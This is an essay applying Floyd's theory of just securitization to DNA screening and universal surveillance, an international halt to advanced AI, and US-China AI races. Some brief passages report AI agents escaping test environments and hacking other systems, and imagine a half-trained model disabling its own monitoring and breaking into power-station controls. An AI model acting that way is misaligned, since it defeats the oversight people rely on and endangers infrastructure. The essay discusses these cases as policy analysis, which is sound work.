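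Engineered pandemics are different because there are several places to stop them. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialized companies, which can check the order and the customer. A White House policy of November 5, 2026 requires these checks for part of the American market. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

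The policy replaces a weaker framework from 2024. It came 15 months after the deadline set by a May 2025 executive order and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, objects that the policy does not cover privately funded work. It wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills that would extend the checks to all suppliers.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want access to the American market. If she is right, screening could become nearly global without the world government that Bostrom's argument seems to require. Screening is not yet that widespread. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika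 and Tessa, 2026), the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, which is the kind of restraint Floyd's necessity test requires.

Disease monitoring is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats Covid-19 as a stress test that revealed failures in existing monitoring, and discusses how to build, fund and govern a system that is always ready. Such a system looks for diseases rather than suspects. For instance, testing a city's sewage can reveal an outbreak without identifying anyone who is ill.

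Stockpiles of vaccines, medicines and protective equipment limit the damage if prevention fails. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the new American policy, 王 (2026) writes that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, but the United States did not join it, and in August 2025 the US health department said it would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines matter for an engineered disease because developers can adapt them to a new virus quickly.

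Unlike the tags, early detection and vaccines work no matter who started the outbreak. Hersman and Nelson criticize AI companies and policymakers for concentrating on the lone attacker and neglecting states and organized terrorist groups. The tags would probably not expose a government's secret weapons program, because that government would run the monitoring station. Vaccines would also help against a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident.

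Most of these measures need no emergency justification, because reasonable people accept similar ones in ordinary times.

| Measure | Burden on people | Ordinary regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Buyers prove who they are, and suppliers pay for checks | Yes; banks also have to check their customers |
| Background checks for staff in high-risk laboratories | Applicants accept vetting | Yes; airport workers accept it too |
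| Testing sewage and anonymous hospital data for new diseases | Very little, if nobody can identify individuals | Yes |
| Stockpiles and vaccine research | Taxes | Yes |
| Compulsory quarantine of a city during an outbreak | Confinement and lost income | No |
| Recording laboratory scientists at home as well as at work | Loss of most of their privacy | No |
| Freedom tags for everyone | Constant recording for life | No |

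By Floyd's main criterion, DNA screening is politicization, since companies already report suspicious payments to the authorities and few people find that unacceptable. Screening might seem borderline because the American policy sends flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and De Londras quotes a passage in which Floyd says the exception can include using a state's existing security apparatus for a new kind of problem.

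Loader would probably welcome this. In the symposium, he asks scholars to pay more attention to democratic politics that can govern risks without securitization, and not only to the limits on securitization once it begins. DNA screening is a modest example. Governments are still introducing it and have underfunded other ordinary measures, so they cannot claim that these measures have failed, and there is therefore no duty to securitize. It is also hard to show that universal surveillance would protect better against engineered pandemics than fully funded ordinary measures would. Bostrom himself recommends starting with many of these measures, though he warns that they protect against only some dangers and perhaps only for a time.

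### Monitoring everyone

The tags could pass Floyd's test of discrimination even though they would record everyone, provided that officials respected certain rights when they acted on the recordings. Floyd lists these rights, which include freedom from arbitrary detention, and does not require the authorities to watch only suspects. Her test differs from the one used in war, where a tactic that treats civilians and soldiers alike is indiscriminate.

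That would be difficult with so few plotters among so many people. Suppose 8,000 people are planning an attack, and the software detects 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter. Most of them might only have to answer a question over the tag's speaker. But Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions locking people up when unreliable indicators suggest they have just over a 1 percent chance of attempting an attack. He does not endorse either policy, and both would be arbitrary detention as the term is ordinarily understood.

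The other two conduct tests are better for identifying what is wrong with the recording itself. Proportionality in conduct forbids using the system for anything except countering the threat that justified it. Bostrom partly agrees, saying his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. But a device that records everything also records affairs, tax fraud and political meetings, and officials would be under constant pressure to use those recordings. Under the necessity test, measures against engineered pandemics would have to focus on a limited number of laboratories and suppliers and leave nearly everyone else alone.

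### An emergency with no end

Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes could end, and so could the emergency measures against them. He says a period of vulnerability closes when people can afford a technology that prevents unacceptable damage, or when the dangerous capability disappears. If neither happens, the world is "permanently vulnerable". It would be even harder to know that a danger from unknown inventions had ended, because no discovery could show that no catastrophic inventions remained. By contrast, geoengineering might have to continue for 110 years, but people could measure how much carbon dioxide remained.

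Read literally, Floyd's timing test would not forbid an endless emergency. The test requires emergency measures to stop once the threat is gone, so if the threat never goes away, the measures could continue forever as long as the other tests were met.

Her definition of securitization also becomes unstable under a permanent threat. It covers measures that most reasonable people would consider unacceptable when there is no relevant threat, and there would be no such times. People who had worn a tag since childhood might find it as normal as a passport, and the surveillance would then stop counting as securitization even though it had not changed. The definition works better if it is based on what people would accept if the danger disappeared, but after a few generations nobody would have the experience to judge that.

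A fixed expiry date is the simplest remedy. It forces a decision, as the pandemic laws did, but that decision can easily become routine, as in De Londras's example of UN counterterrorism bodies, whose mandates always get renewed. With surveillance, the cameras can also stay in place after the legal power expires. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle once it existed. An expiry clause would have to require the authorities to collect the tags and delete the recordings. If the danger were still real, attackers who knew the date in advance could also wait until then to act.

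A better rule would make governments prove the threat again at regular intervals, and end the measures if they could not. The evidence could come from the plots the system intercepts, since a lack of attacks could mean either that the surveillance works or that it was never needed. If 8,000 people wanted to destroy civilization, had the means, and one in a hundred of them tried each year, police watching everyone should intercept about 80 plots a year. If they found none in five years, either the estimate was far too high or the system was missing the plots, and the case for keeping it would be weak either way.

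Nobody could run this check before the weapon existed, so it would not help with a system built in advance for unknown inventions. It would also need honest reviewers. Officials whose jobs depended on the system would decide what counted as a plot, and they would want to keep the details secret. Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, Monrad and colleagues want public information about DNA screening to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. A court or parliamentary committee could examine the evidence in private. But under universal surveillance the judges and politicians would wear tags too, so the officials they were meant to supervise could hear their conversations.

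The remaining option is to convert the emergency measures into ordinary law. This is the right approach for DNA screening, and governments can take it without first declaring an emergency. The American policy calls for a review at least every four years, so officials can adapt it as technology changes without pretending the danger will soon end. But a law that made the freedom tag permanent would still be securitization, however many legislators voted for it. Conversion ends an emergency only if the government first reduces the measures to something people would accept without an emergency.

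Emergency powers against a lasting danger are therefore easiest to justify as a temporary measure until some protection is ready. Suppose investigators had decisive evidence that several groups were about to release an engineered virus, and a vaccine was a year away. Intensive surveillance of the suspects and the relevant suppliers could pass Floyd's tests for that year if the government was also paying for the vaccine and a court reviewed the evidence every few months. The emergency would end once most people had the vaccine, although the knowledge of how to make the virus would remain. If no vaccine or other protection against a black ball was possible, the emergency would have no such end, and a government that began universal surveillance would have to admit that it was proposing a permanent change in how people live.

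## An enforced international halt to advanced AI

Halting development of the most powerful AI would take much less surveillance than Bostrom's freedom tags. Companies train these systems on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, so inspectors could monitor those centers and leave most people alone. Several proposals rely on this to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. The fear is that such a system would pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody could stop it.

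Floyd has not applied her theory to a halt, and nobody else appears to have done so in print, so the verdicts here are not hers. They vary by measure, because a halt could involve anything from refusing a company a license to bombing a data center.

### What the proposals would ban

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Writing in TIME, he argued that a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations in which an AI system learns from data. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the members should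 be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war that his plan might cause. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that a nuclear-armed state should not be able to deter a conventional strike by threatening to retaliate. He added that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

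MIRI researchers later wrote a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

| Question | Yudkowsky (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
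| What training is banned? | All large runs, under a ceiling that falls over time | Runs above 10^24 operations; inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 |
| What happens to existing AI? | Governments shut down the large clusters | People may keep using it, but may not retrain it with more than 10^23 operations |
| What about research? | No separate ban | Controls or bans on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and on better AI chips |
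| Who checks? | Governments track every chip sold and use their intelligence services | Inspectors visit registered data centers and interview researchers; whistleblowers get protection and asylum |
| What follows a breach? | An airstrike if necessary | Sanctions first; sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort |

The 10^24 limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many operations to train. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility within 120 days.

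MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated the proposal in May, and others have since made proposals of their own. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Campaigner Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published the same day in September, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

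Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) describes a milder proposal, which OpenAI made on November 30. The leading companies would agree on limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

### Licensing and the EU AI Act

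The mildest way to stop a dangerous system is to refuse permission for it. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Regulators have similar powers over medicines and aircraft, and few people object, so by Floyd's criterion using these powers is politicization and does not need to pass her tests for just securitization.

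An essay in the British magazine New Humanist praises the act for its democratic origins and its focus on high-risk uses, but criticizes it for having no firm expiry date. The lack of an expiry date would be a serious fault in an emergency law, but it matters much less in an ordinary law, which a parliament can amend at any time.

A bigger weakness is that a dangerous system could do harm before it reaches the market. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests.

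Requiring a license for training itself would close this gap, and it could amount to a halt. The British government's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of November 29 that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe (quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). If the law required companies to prove such a system safe before training it, none could, and the regulator would have to refuse them all, as drug regulators refuse unproven medicines. A handful of companies would lose a great deal of money, but most reasonable people would probably accept the rule. Such a halt could therefore be ordinary politics, though only in the countries that passed the law.

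### A national stop order

A government might also use emergency powers to stop a company in the middle of a training run. Suppose safety testers find that a half-trained model has repeatedly switched off its own monitoring and broken into the control systems of power stations, but the company intends to continue training it. The government then seals the data center for 90 days while independent experts investigate.

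This order could pass Floyd's tests. The evidence concerns a particular system, and a long enough loss of power and water could destroy a country's ability to meet its people's basic needs. The testers would still have to show that the model could do that much damage, because bad behavior in a weak system is only a warning. Sealing one building would very likely stop the run, and the harm from a 90-day delay would be small. The order would also have an end date. The government's sincerity would be more doubtful if it let its own military continue a similar project.

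The same power is much less effective against superintelligence in general. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An open-ended American stop order would then cause lasting harm but only a short delay. It could still pass the test of success if the government used those months to negotiate with China and the pause made the negotiations more likely to work.

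The permanent ban that Barrett describes has the same weakness, though it might not count as securitization. Many countries have banned human cloning through ordinary laws, and a ban on one product that nobody has yet built would interfere with few people's lives. Much would depend on how the new department enforced it.

### A treaty with inspections and sanctions

A treaty could keep other countries from continuing to develop advanced AI. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an executive council, which other states could later join. The council would oversee a technical body that registered chips, approved medium-sized training runs and set the limits. A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to advanced chips.

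Data center inspections have a close counterpart in ordinary politics. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Their treaty would leave most data centers in private hands. People who accept nuclear inspections would have little reason to find data center inspections much worse.

The controls on research are harder to accept. Governments would forbid people to publish, teach or fund prohibited work. They would also track where former AI researchers work and place foreign auditors in some organizations. Penalties could be severe, and the proposal suggests that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Most reasonable people would ordinarily object to a government that jailed a computer scientist for publishing an algorithm, so this part of the treaty is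 securitization.

There is a serious argument for restricting AI research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could use 10^22 operations to train a model as capable as one that had needed 10^24. Monitoring begins at 10^22 operations, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about a week. Limits on chips alone would therefore fail unless governments kept lowering them until they applied to home computers. If the danger is real, restricting a few thousand researchers may do less harm than monitoring everyone's computer.

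The banned topics would have to stay narrow to pass Floyd's necessity test. The head of the technical body could immediately widen them for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, and the council could keep the change in place after that. Researchers would need clear notice of each change, because it would be arbitrary to punish someone for breaking a rule they could not have known about.

Right intention is also in doubt. The two countries with the most advanced AI would decide what everyone else may build, and could use the treaty to protect their lead over the rest. But the United States would also be giving up its lead over China, and a government that accepts such a large loss is more likely to be sincere.

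The voting rules are a greater problem. The council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft lets each country gather its own intelligence to make up for this, but that returns the judgment to two rivals with little reason to trust each other's evidence.

Sanctions, which Yudkowsky acknowledges can starve families, raise a separate question of necessity. Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips would harm far fewer people than a general trade embargo and would act directly on the threat, so it should come first.

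### How well inspectors could check compliance

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and are visible from above. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000 H100s. Finding smaller ones would depend more on sales records, whistleblowers and the cooperation of local police.

That leaves a gap. By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, so at the same efficiency a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days. The treaty's limit is meant to be cautious, though, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a very large secret project, provided training did not become much more efficient in the meantime.

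AI research is harder to monitor than chips. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but millions of people know the basics of machine learning, and a few of them might find an approach that needs little computing power. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. Chips with built-in monitoring could eventually make some inspections unnecessary, but the draft estimates that these will take another two to five years to develop.

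AI research has also changed since they wrote. Their treaty lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that these are not dangerous. They warn that if AI could do much of the work of developing better AI, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, companies are already using AI to develop new models. A treaty signed now might therefore have to be more intrusive than theirs, which would make it harder to justify.

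### Lost medicines and economic growth

Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make superintelligence a public concern, told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must eventually involve developing it. Such systems might cure diseases, extend lives and speed up the move to clean energy. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not quantify either.

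A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figures. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay results in 6 million deaths. If a halt lowered the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, it would save an expected 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, and would do more good than harm if it lasted less than about 67 years. If it lowered the risk by only half a point, it would save an expected 40 million, and would do more harm than good after less than seven years. According to the draft, a halt might last decades.

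Floyd's proportionality test makes a halt harder for its advocates to justify. They argue that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse of AI and conflict between states, and that people might support it for those reasons alone. But if governments justify the halt by the danger of extinction, the test excludes those benefits while still counting the medicines lost because of the halt.

Exceptions would reduce the loss. The draft allows the technical body to approve larger training runs for medicine and self-driving cars, and does not restrict most specialized research. Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban. Under the necessity test, governments would have to keep such an exemption unless they had good evidence that it would defeat the purpose of the halt.

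### Force against a state that refuses

The MIRI draft permits a member state to attack AI facilities anywhere if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the state must first try milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. These rules closely resemble Floyd's tests of right intention, conduct and termination.

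They are weaker on evidence. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the main limit and had no such ability. A breach of the treaty is good evidence that a government has broken a promise, or that a non-member has ignored rules it never agreed to, but it isn't decisive evidence of a threat to anyone's survival. Before using force, a state would need to know much more about the particular project.

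Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance like those that former enemies have formed against a common danger. But the people at the data center may not have attacked anyone and may believe their work is safe. McMahan's objection to preventive war applies to them, and a strike that killed them would have to satisfy the ethics of war as well as Floyd's tests.

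The risk of a wider war may decide whether a strike is proportionate. Suppose a data center in a nuclear-armed state has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and bombing it would only halve that chance, because the state might rebuild in secret. The strike would save 40 million expected lives. If it also had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would cause 20 million expected deaths and still be proportionate. If the data center's chance of causing extinction were only 0.1 percent, the strike would save 4 million expected lives, a fifth of the expected deaths from war, and would be disproportionate. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows easily from his belief that extinction is the likely result. For anyone less certain, the conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well enough.

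He argues that the allies should announce in advance what they would attack, because uncertainty about such commitments can lead to war. This is sensible once a coalition has decided to use force, and a clear threat may also make an attack unnecessary. But he says the allies should be equally explicit even if their belief about the danger were false, which shows that a clear warning does nothing to make an attack just.

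His main precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He suggests that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi program, concluded that the attack instead prompted a secret effort to build a bomb. A strike on a data center could likewise persuade a government to move its chips underground.

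On present evidence, force against a nuclear-armed state fails the proportionality test. Force against a weaker state might pass if inspectors had strong evidence about a specific project and sanctions had failed. Even then, it would be better to cut the project's power supply than to bomb a building with people inside.

### When a halt would end

Scher and colleagues say the restrictions should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open, but suggest that signs of this include a broad consensus on how to align superintelligence and a research field with a record of solving such problems over several years.

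Their own argument makes these conditions hard to meet. They expect the most difficult problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Researchers could not study such systems during a halt, so any evidence would come from weaker ones. Either the council would have to accept evidence that the authors now consider inadequate, or the halt would never end.

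The voting rules also favor keeping the halt. Lifting the restrictions would require the agreement of both the United States and China, and either could refuse, even after the danger had passed, if it expected to lose the resulting race. Floyd's timing test would then require the halt to end, but the treaty would allow one government to prevent that. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

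An automatic expiry date would have the opposite fault, since either country could start a race by refusing to renew. Lifting the halt in steps would be safer. The council could agree in advance on tests for a slightly more capable system, permit one monitored project to build it, and raise the limit if the results were good. OpenAI's proposal has this advantage, although companies that profit from higher limits should not judge the results.

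### Whether governments have tried ordinary politics

A duty to impose an emergency halt would normally begin only after milder measures had failed. In late 2026, most of those measures have hardly started. The European Commission, for example, has had its new powers for four months. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

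Britain has a plan but no agreement. On November 30 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
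- Independent experts check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The statement mentions neither a halt nor sanctions. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the international agreement first. That order is risky because one reluctant power could delay the domestic law as well as the agreement.

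In September, leaders at the United Nations called for countries to slow down and coordinate. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed this but said the situation needed practical solutions.

Ordinary politics has therefore not failed in Floyd's sense, and governments have no duty yet to impose an emergency halt unless there is good evidence that ordinary rules would come too late. Burnham's warning that AI may soon improve itself without human direction is a reason to look for such evidence. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the AI Security Institute's view that existing safety methods have significant limitations. But this view concerns what engineers can do and does not show that a licensing law would fail. If anything, it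 suggests that a strict one would stop the riskiest projects.

Some supporters of a halt think there is no time for gradual measures. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text on the If Anyone Builds It website, advises against smaller first steps because the danger may not become clearer until it is too late. The 2025 draft includes a staged plan that begins with American and Chinese officials sharing information and setting up hotlines. This plan fits Floyd's theory better because each stage would produce evidence about whether the next was necessary.

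### Threat language and risk language

How officials talk about AI may affect which measures they choose. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in a journal of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells analyzed 25 statements from US government bodies, technical experts and the press. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

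Threat-based language names an enemy and calls for urgent exceptional action, while risk-based language deals with the conditions that could lead to harm and favors precautions. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 10.7 percent of the codes assigned to its text, and regulation for 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.6 percent and regulation for 20.3 percent. Most of the technical experts treated humanity as the thing to protect, while government bodies usually spoke of the nation.

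Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor managing risks and eventually bringing AI into ordinary policy. They think talk of threats encourages arms races and lets governments bypass normal procedures, though they warn that constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure.

Their evidence supports the distinction better than the recommendation. A national security commission will write about military matters, so the contrast with the executive order is not surprising. The sample is small and entirely American, with CNN and the *New York Times* representing the press. Word counts cannot show how dangerous AI is or which policies work. Burnham's announcement is a counterexample, since he spoke of a dangerous tipping point and then proposed disclosure and independent checks.

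They also judge that registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. That seems too strong, because governments do all three with nuclear power stations under ordinary law, without declaring an emergency.

### The case for a halt

The best argument for a halt is that waiting could make every later option more harmful. Today a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and the largest training runs happen in buildings visible from satellites. If chips spread and training becomes cheaper, a government trying to stop superintelligence ten years from now might have to monitor home computers. An early halt could affect a few companies and several thousand researchers. Floyd's necessity test favors the less harmful measure, which might be the early halt.

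An unnecessary halt would also be a less serious mistake than allowing extinction, because humanity could recover from the halt. The people building these systems take the risk of extinction seriously. The argument is strongest for a halt that governments can lift, which is why the MIRI draft's weak rules for ending a halt matter so much.

### The case against a halt

The main argument against a halt is that the evidence does not yet establish a just cause. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious, and others relied on speculative growth models. Few considered the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend.

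The review is a fair warning against treating published alarm as proof, but poor arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers found in a September 2024 search, which excludes many of the tests published by AI companies and safety institutes. It therefore provides little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

New Humanist objects on political grounds that frightened democracies may give up public debate, judicial review and expiry dates, and that the laws they pass can outlast the fear. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would itself concentrate power in very few people, perhaps one to ten. That may be true, but their treaty would leave the two strongest governments in charge of the most capable existing AI, with no clear date for giving up control.

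A halt could also fail suddenly. The draft leaves the world's AI chips in place, despite the acknowledged risk that a country which abandoned the treaty might build superintelligence before others could react. Destroying the chips would give everyone more warning, perhaps a decade, but would also end the useful work that existing AI does.

These objections count heavily against long research bans and military force, but much less against registering large chip clusters and training inspectors, which governments could begin now under ordinary law. A government that had done this could impose a narrow halt within days if better evidence of the danger appeared, without first searching the country for chips.

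## State AI races and sabotage of rival projects

An international halt would need the United States and China to cooperate. If they do not, either could try to build superintelligence first or to stop the other from building it. Nobody appears to have applied Floyd's tests to these two measures in print, so the verdicts here are not hers. The closest work is a doctoral thesis, described in *Articles by Rhys Lewis-Jones* (2025), that combines Sears's existential security with Floyd's theory to challenge the case for nuclear deterrence.

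### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of its essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever builds superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed most of a huge army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let one country disable another's nuclear weapons.

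Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with this power could rule forever, because robotic police and soldiers would never rebel. He also thinks a longer lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could delay for six months to fix a safety problem, while a country two months ahead would be afraid to stop. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could secretly break it and win within months. In his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would instead offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on weapons, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and stay out of China's affairs.

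In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would be constantly monitored and less free to leave. He says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also calls the project the only sane option. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended something similar. It also claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

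Much of this could be ordinary policy. Governments already pay companies such as Boeing to develop weapons, and they vet the staff. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AI turns out to be an ingredient in thousands of products, a government can protect its military secrets without controlling the whole industry. The project would become securitization if the government forced companies to merge or kept researchers from leaving. Floyd allows conscription only when emergency action is a duty, partly because conscription takes away people's freedom to choose their work and to move. But people outside the project would bear the heaviest burden, since they would face the risk of a disaster without having agreed to it.

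### Sears's study of great powers

Nathan Sears, who defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023), studied what happens when governments have to choose between protecting their own nation and protecting humanity. He wanted to know why great powers had agreed on extraordinary action against some existential threats and not others. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) lists biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons among the threats on which they agreed. They did not agree on international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

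The thesis abstract, which appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes three detailed case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI from 2014. In each, Sears looked at the contest between "humanity securitization", which presents the danger as a threat to everyone, and "national securitization", which presents it as a threat to one country. He used three factors to explain which one prevailed:

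- how stable the balance of power was
- how powerful the domestic groups on each side were, and what they wanted
- what political leaders believed about the threat

Sears found that leaders can agree when they see the danger as a threat to humanity. When they see it mainly as a national matter, they fear each other more than the shared danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of three factors. States may also have agreed to the convention on biological weapons more because they were giving up little than because of how leaders described the threat. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it still had its nuclear arsenal. Belfield doubts that the convention was a success, since the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history. He suggests the superpowers' limits on missile defenses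 were a better example of agreement. Sears also finished his thesis just before the release of ChatGPT, so his findings on AI predate most of the political attention to it.

Other scholars explain these failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. The author's post about it, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that Harry Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized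 the danger, too much depended on the weapons to give them up easily. A national AI project could likewise make AI hard to give up if it created budgets, careers and military plans before anyone knew how dangerous the technology was.

### Whether the rival is a real threat

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) uses Sears's findings to argue that *Situational Awareness* helps create the race it claims to predict. If officials come to believe their nation's survival depends on winning, they will fund the project and dismiss alternatives such as a pause. Deogin also points out that if both governments expect superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, each has a reason to attack before the other gets it. Aschenbrenner also expects tremendous incentives for a first strike.

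The best reply is that a rival's lead could be a real threat, whatever language people use to describe it. The loss of a democracy is existential on Floyd's definition. Aschenbrenner cites the Chinese government's detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as evidence of how that government might use complete dominance. If China is going to race anyway, American restraint will not prevent Chinese dominance.

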